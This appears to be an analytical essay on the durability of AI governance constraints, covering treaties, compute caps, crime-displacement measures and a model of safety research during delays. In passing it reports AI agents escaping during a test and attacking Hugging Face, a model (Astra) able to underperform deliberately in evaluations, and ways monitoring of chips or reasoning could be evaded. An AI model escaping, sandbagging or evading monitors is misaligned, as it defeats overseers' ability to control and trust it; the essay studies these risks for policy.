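Even a government that sincerely intended to hold back would have to convince others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related problem. It uses "restraint" to mean a decision by the United States not to threaten another country's survival, even if powerful AI made that easy, rather than a pause in AI development. A rival that did not believe the United States would show this restraint might attack first to keep it from getting such AI.

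A promise made now would have to hold after AI had made the United States much stronger, when the penalty for breaking it could look trivial. In the first payoff table, a developer gains 2 points by breaking a joint pause, so any penalty above 2 would deter it. If winning alone were worth 20 points, the penalty would have to exceed 12.

Intentions can change as well. A new president may not share a predecessor's aims, and someone content with equality today may want dominance once it becomes possible. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI reporting less than 15 months after Biden issued it, which gives foreign governments a reason to doubt promises that rest on one administration.

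A public promise is a weak remedy for these problems. American voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they think the country gained from it. Other governments usually enforce promises through later dealings, but these may not matter to a country that has become overwhelmingly powerful. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it difficult or impossible for America to use its advantage in this way. Some of the more effective mechanisms they discuss need technology that does not exist yet.

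But rivals may not need complete reassurance. They may doubt that AI can give any country such dominance, or expect to catch up before America could exploit it. A modest increase in their confidence might then be enough to make war look like the worse option.

Promises from companies may reassure foreign governments even less. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of American state power. Beijing might likewise think Washington could end a pause by Anthropic or OpenAI. A verified halt avoids part of the problem, because a country cannot misuse a superintelligence it has not built, but each side must still trust the inspections.

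### New powers and new conflicts

The treaty would let governments monitor data centres, keep track of researchers and decide which training runs go ahead. Officials could use these powers against domestic opponents, and a council of two countries could use them to hold other countries back. In those cases the threat would have shifted from an uncontrolled AI system to an unaccountable government.

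Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the system, but argue that racing would concentrate power far more. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their comparison is strongest if superintelligence is near. If it is many decades away, people would live under the monitoring for a long time before it prevented anything.

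Enforcement might also cause a war if members sabotaged or attacked a data centre in a country that had not joined and that country retaliated. Without a treaty, however, a country might attack a rival because it feared losing the race. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues, who wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, among those who consider it most likely. Inspections could reduce the danger of war between members by letting each confirm that the others were not close to superintelligence. The danger would then be greatest between the coalition and the countries outside it.

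### The test ban of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty shows how an agreement can nearly eliminate one harm while the activity that causes it continues. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections. Distant instruments could detect an explosion in the air, but they could not reliably tell a small underground one from an earthquake.

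The three countries kept to the ban on atmospheric tests, and fallout declined. UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee that assesses the effects of radiation, estimates that the average annual dose from these tests peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963 and fell to about 0.005 by the end of the century. France and China did not sign the treaty and carried out more than 60 atmospheric tests between them before China's last one in 1980, so the treaty did not stop all new fallout.

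Testing moved underground, where the United States and the Soviet Union conducted more than a thousand further tests. They kept improving their weapons, and the world's stockpile roughly doubled, to about 70,000 warheads in 1986. The shift greatly reduced the harm from fallout, since an underground explosion usually leaves most of its radioactive material in the rock, but it did little to reduce the threat of nuclear war.

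A similar agreement on AI might stop companies from releasing dangerous models but let them build and use those models internally. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not stop a model from helping to create a more dangerous successor or from breaking out during a test, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban the development of superintelligence itself, a much greater sacrifice than the nuclear powers made when they gave up atmospheric tests. Those powers could still get the weapons they wanted, and each spared its own citizens some fallout by stopping, whatever its rivals did. A developer that stops work on superintelligence gets little protection if another goes on to build it.

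Compliance with the atmospheric nuclear test ban was also easier to check. An explosion in the atmosphere leaves debris that other countries can collect from the air, while a forbidden training run can look from outside like ordinary work in a data centre. French and Chinese tests added to the fallout without undoing most of the reduction, but one country outside an AI treaty could undo all of the treaty's protection by building a single superintelligence that nobody could control.

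## How to judge whether a constraint will last

The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests has held among its three original signatories for more than sixty years, while OpenAI's training pause of September 2026 lasted 11 days. Most proposed constraints on AI are too new to have such a record, so judging whether they will last requires looking at how they could fail and whether anyone could then restore them.

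### Failures that governments cannot undo

In *The Closing Window*, MIRI researcher Barnett describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, even if they later wanted to. He assumes a regime like the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. He rates four of these losses as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse.

| Area | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
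|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of newly made ones | – |
| Training limits | – | Developers learn to train across many small clusters; restrictions on research fail | Training methods keep improving; a new approach or heavy use of inference makes the limit obsolete |
| Dangerous models | – | – | Somebody trains one; somebody releases one; a system that can run and copy itself without people gets out |
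| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries | – |

Training a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Ordinary training puts copies on many chips, and developers save intermediate versions. The company that trained the model could hide a copy more easily than any outsider could steal one, and a thief might have taken one before surveillance began. Barnett describes verified deletion as an unsolved problem, so the rating of "almost impossible to reverse" is justified for now, though a technical solution would change it.

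If owners learn to deceive the devices that monitor their chips, governments still have other options, so Barnett rates this failure as reversible. Governments could demand to see everything the chips do or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Switching them off would restore trust between the governments, but people would lose whatever useful work the chips had been doing.

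The rating for losing track of existing chips is more doubtful because it covers two rather different cases. The table in *The Closing Window* lists the loss as difficult to reverse, but in the text Barnett writes that wide proliferation "might be effectively irreversible". He thinks governments could more easily reverse the hiding of chips in secret facilities, given enough political support.

Whether a limit on chips lasts also depends on how quickly training methods improve. If governments control all new chips and a tenth of the hidden ones break each year, 59 per cent of the hidden stock is left after five years. But if better methods also make each working chip three times as effective every year, the hidden stock becomes 2.7 times as useful each year, and about 140 times as useful after five. Maintaining the limit therefore seems "difficult" if governments also stop most of the research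 into training methods, and "almost impossible" if they don't.

Rating the failures one at a time can also mislead, because a reversible failure can cause an irreversible one. Barnett marks the connections between failures in his table, and by his account eight of the other fourteen could lead directly to somebody training a dangerous model. A state that refuses inspections can change its mind. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But while the inspectors are away, restrictions on research may fail, methods may improve, and somebody may use the better methods to train a dangerous model. Readmitting the inspectors would not undo any of this.

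As Barnett says, there is no way to tell how many untracked chips are too many. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips and developing monitoring devices now, while they still have the choice. His argument is strong if these measures are cheap, as he believes, but much weaker if they are expensive, since the need to act before the danger is visible could be used to justify almost any precaution.

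Some of the preparations also take a long time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that on-chip meters, which would count a chip's operations, need 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to become widespread, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. By the erosion formula for training caps, a cap at a thousandth of the dangerous amount lasts 6.3 years if methods improve threefold a year. If governments began work on the meters only when they imposed the cap, the meters might be ready at about the time the cap stopped working, and governments would have to rely on human inspectors until then.

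### Measuring how much harm moves

A constraint can also stay in force but shift the harm elsewhere. Paz considers this normal whenever people adapt to a rule, but gives no measurements. Criminologists have measured such shifts, because people often object that locks and police patrols just send burglars to the next street.

Their tool is the *weighted displacement quotient*, which Bowers and Johnson introduced in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*. It compares crime in three places: a target area *A*, where the authorities have intervened, a neighbouring area *B*, and a control area *C*, which is too far away to be affected. With 0 for the period before the intervention and 1 for the period after it, the formula is

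WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Dividing by the control area's figures removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as a fall in crime across the whole city.

If burglaries fall from 100 to 60 in the target area and rise from 50 to 60 next door, while the control area stays at 100, the quotient is (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.6 − 1), or −0.25. This means that a quarter of the 40 burglaries removed from the target area moved next door. A quotient below −1 means that burglaries rose more next door than they fell in the target area. A positive quotient normally means that crime fell in the neighbouring area too, which criminologists call a *diffusion of benefits*.

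| Target area | Neighbouring area | Control area | Quotient | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 60 | 50 to 60 | 100 to 100 | −0.25 | A quarter of the gain moved next door |
| 100 to 60 | 50 to 60 | 100 to 80 | −1 | All of the gain moved next door |
| 100 to 60 | 50 to 40 | 100 to 100 | +0.25 | The neighbouring area benefited too |
| 100 to 140 | 50 to 60 | 100 to 100 | +0.25 | None: crime rose in both areas |

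A one-fifth fall in crime in the control area is enough to change the result from modest to complete displacement. Bowers and Johnson attribute displacement to an intervention only if crime has fallen in the target area, because otherwise an intervention that failed completely can produce the same quotient as one that worked, as the bottom row shows.

In *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, Cahill (2011) applied the measure to five public housing sites in Milwaukee and Washington during their redevelopment. She looked for displaced crime in two rings around each site, one within 1,000 feet and the other from 1,000 to 2,000 feet. In Washington the benefits consistently spread to the surrounding streets, while in Milwaukee the results were mixed and included some displacement. Cahill stresses that the quotient only describes how the crime numbers changed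 and cannot rule out chance or some other cause.

Displacement is much less common than the objection assumes. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit, such as better locks and lighting. They found displacement in 26 per cent of 574 observations and a diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell beyond the intended target, in 27 per cent. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall comparison, the amount of crime displaced to other places tended to be smaller than the reduction in the target area.

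These percentages are a rough guide. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, a weaker standard than showing that displacement happened. Evaluators had also looked for some kinds of displacement far more often than others. The Center lists 272 examinations of whether crime had moved to another place, and 23 per cent found signs that it had. Only 31 examined whether offenders had waited and struck at another time, but 36 per cent of those found signs that they had. This kind of displacement most resembles a delayed AI threat, and criminologists have studied it the least.

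Researchers could calculate a similar quotient for AI. In a hypothetical case, an export ban slows the growth of a country's domestic computing power, so it rises only from 100 units to 120. The computing power its companies rent abroad rises from 50 to 130, while a comparable country without restrictions doubles its computing power from 100 to 200. The quotient is (0.65 − 0.5)/(0.6 − 1), or about −0.38. The ban worked even though computing power rose everywhere, but renting abroad cancelled more than a third of its effect.

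A comparable unrestricted country would be hard to find. If the blocked chips are sold there instead, that country will have more of them than it would have had without the ban. The comparison would then overstate the ban's effect and understate displacement. A worldwide treaty would leave no unrestricted country to compare with.

There are also reasons to expect more displacement in AI than in burglary. Many burglars choose targets in places they know, and some give up when those targets become difficult. An AI company with billions of dollars at stake can pay people to look for another way, and an AI agent can try thousands of ways itself. Crime researchers mostly look for displacement in the surrounding streets, whereas computing work can move to another continent. Paz would also look for shifts to less visible actors, to decentralised infrastructure, and from technical failures to organisational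 ones.

Counting incidents can hide the most important difference between them, which is how much harm each does. A quotient of −0.25 indicates a net benefit when every burglary does about the same damage. But if a constraint prevents forty small AI accidents and causes ten elsewhere, one of them a catastrophe, it has made things worse. The crime studies are good evidence that blocked harm doesn't always reappear, but they can't show how much of it would reappear in AI.

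### What a delay is worth

A constraint that only postpones a threat is still worth having if people use the time to make the threat smaller. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* how productive safety research would have to be. Gan imagines a regulator that promises that the leading AI developer's monthly risk of permanently losing control of AI will never exceed a ceiling, and that no stage of development will arrive more than a fixed number of months late, so that a rival cannot take the lead.

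The developer divides its compute between serving customers, building more capable models and safety research. Safety knowledge reduces the danger of every later model by the same proportion. In slightly simplified notation, the regulator can keep both promises only if

a ≥ ln(h/c) / [σ · y · (T + L)]

The symbols mean:

- *a* is the productivity of safety research, where 1 is the value in Gan's main scenario.
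- *h* is the monthly hazard of running the final, most capable model without any safety knowledge.
- *c* is the ceiling on the monthly hazard.
- σ is the most safety knowledge that a month of research can add at the developer's usual level of effort, if *a* is 1.
- *y* is how many times faster the developer learns if it puts all its compute into safety.
- *T* is how many months development takes at full speed.
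- *L* is how many months of delay the regulator can allow.

The numerator is the safety knowledge the final model needs, on a scale where each extra 0.69 (ln 2) halves the danger. The denominator is the most the developer could learn in the available time if *a* were 1.

In Gan's scenario, *h* is 2.82 a month and *c* is 0.0492. These hazards are rates, so they can be greater than 1, and they correspond to a 94 per cent and a 4.8 per cent chance of catastrophe within a month. Safety research has to reduce the hazard by a factor of about 57, and ln(57) is about 4.05. With σ at 0.086 and *y* at 2.74, the developer learns at most 0.236 a month, so it needs at least 17.2 months to reach 4.05. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may take 12 more, for a total of 30. The lowest workable value of *a* is therefore 17.2/30, or 0.57. If safety research is less productive than that, no policy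 can satisfy both promises.

This assumes that the developer stops everything else. If it keeps to its usual level of effort, 5 per cent of its compute, *y* is 1 and the same learning takes 47 months, so an extra year would not be enough.

Passing the test does not guarantee success either, because a developer that puts all its compute into safety never builds the final model. Gan describes a plan that could work in practice. For the first 12 months, the developer does only safety research. Its compute quadruples in that time, so the original 18-month schedule, which would have taken half its compute at the start, now takes an eighth. The developer spends the rest on safety. Under this plan, it keeps both promises if *a* is at least 0.69. At that value, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for full speed in the main scenario. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows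 whether any plan would work.

Customers would get nothing for 30 months under this plan. Gan puts the loss at 13 per cent of the value of the developer's services over five years, which looks small next to the reduction in risk. But few companies could survive 30 months without serving customers, and any that tried would be under heavy pressure to give up early.

Delays can also do harm in the model. A month's pause reduces the total hazard by about mA − w, where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the total hazard still to come and *w* is the monthly hazard of keeping the current AI model running. At the start of the scenario, the reduction is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. At the developer's usual level of safety research, it falls below zero at about month 16, when the current AI model is already dangerous and little hazard is still to come. If safety research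 achieves nothing, a limit on capability research that stretches development to 30 months raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because each dangerous AI model stays in use for longer.

A later pause can be better than an early one. If half of what researchers learn from early models no longer applies to the final ones, and stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive, the best time for a 12-month pause is about nine months in. But if the danger has already passed the ceiling by then, the pause comes too late for the regulator to keep its promise.

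The 75 per cent, the 18 months and the 12 months are judgements rather than forecasts. They come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units like these. Gan also assumes that the developer obeys the rules and that the danger ends when the final model arrives. The most useful result is that time counts only when multiplied by a rate of learning, so anyone who proposes a delay should be able to say what people will learn during it and how quickly.

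### Seven questions

The questions below draw on the cases and models described so far. Nobody has tested whether they predict which constraints last.

1. What holds the constraint up: physical law, scarcity, design, legislation or a promise?
2. Who gains from lifting it? The worst case is a constraint whose keepers would profit most from its removal.
3. How fast does it erode if nobody lifts it?
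4. Would anyone see it fail in time to act? At OpenAI, staff saw the agents' message board in May and the attack on Hugging Face still happened in July.
5. Could anyone restore it afterwards?
6. Is the next route easier to guard than the blocked one?
7. Would other constraints fail at the same time?

How quickly people can restore a constraint may matter as much as how often it fails. A constraint that works for five years on average and then takes three months to repair is in force about 95 per cent of the time. If the repair takes five years, the constraint is in force half the time. For some threats even three months is too long, since a developer can publish a model's weights in a moment.

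A second constraint can add much less protection than it seems to if the same event could remove both. If two constraints each have a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 per cent. But if about half of each one's risk comes from a 5 per cent chance that a new government will abolish both, and the remaining risks are independent, the chance that both fail is about 5.3 per cent.

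The table applies the questions to a treaty cap on training compute, data filtering in an open-weight model, readable reasoning, and a pause that a company sets for itself.

| Question | Compute cap | Data filtering | Readable reasoning | Voluntary pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What holds it up? | Agreement between states, inspections and scarce chips | The absence of certain texts from the training data | Models' need to write out long reasoning, and developers' choices | The company's own decision |
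| Who gains from lifting it? | Developers, and states that fear a rival | Attackers, and biologists with legitimate uses | Developers, who can save computing power | The company itself |
| How fast does it erode? | A 1,000-fold gap closes in 1.7 to 6.3 years | As soon as somebody retrains the model, perhaps for under $100 if it is small | OpenAI reported a decline within six months | OpenAI's lasted 11 days; Anthropic planned about six weeks |
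| Is failure visible in time? | Probably at large sites, less so at small or secret ones | No, since retraining can happen in private | Partly, because developers can test for it | Only if insiders or evaluators may speak |
| Can anyone restore it? | Yes, but not once somebody has trained a dangerous model | Not in published weights | Perhaps, by further training | Yes, if the company stops again in time |
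| Is the next route easier to guard? | No: inference and small clusters are harder to watch | Partly: attackers still need data and laboratory skill | No: actions alone usually reveal less | No: the next route is a rival |
| Do other constraints fail with it? | Yes: limits on research depend on the same treaty | Yes: retraining can also remove refusals | Yes: every monitor that reads the text | Often: rivals have less reason to keep pausing |

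One answer can outweigh the rest, so the answers do not add up to a score. Data filtering, for example, does badly mainly because the weights are public. If the developer kept the weights private, the same filter could last as long as they stayed secure and the developer chose not to undo it.

For the compute cap, the answer on visibility is the least certain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, across ten kinds of model, from signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested such software against developers who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when they spread a training run over several providers. So far, laws that use compute thresholds have relied on figures that companies report themselves. A treaty between rivals would need much better evidence, and its members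 would have to start collecting it before the cap eroded.

The advantage of readable reasoning over the other three is that developers can measure its decline before any harm occurs, as OpenAI did with Astra. But a model that can deliberately do badly in evaluations, as Astra could when told to, might also pass a readability test it should have failed. The measurements are most trustworthy while models are still poor at controlling what they write, which is a reason to set a minimum standard early.

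A voluntary pause may not need to last long, although it looks weakest in the table. At the fitted rate in Gan's scenario, six weeks of safety research at the usual level of effort would remove about 11 per cent of all later hazard. Moving the developer's compute from capability research into safety as well would raise that to about 23 per cent. Real pauses may achieve much less, because the rate is a guess and a company can keep improving its models in other ways during a pause. A company could make a short pause more valuable by publishing in advance what it intends to learn and letting outsiders check whether it did.

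Combining constraints helps most when they depend on different people. A new government could withdraw from a treaty that caps AI resources, but withdrawing would not restore the texts that a company had filtered out of an existing model's training data. The cap would not stop anyone from retraining the model on those texts, however, so a regulator that wanted the two constraints to support each other would also have to protect the model's weights.
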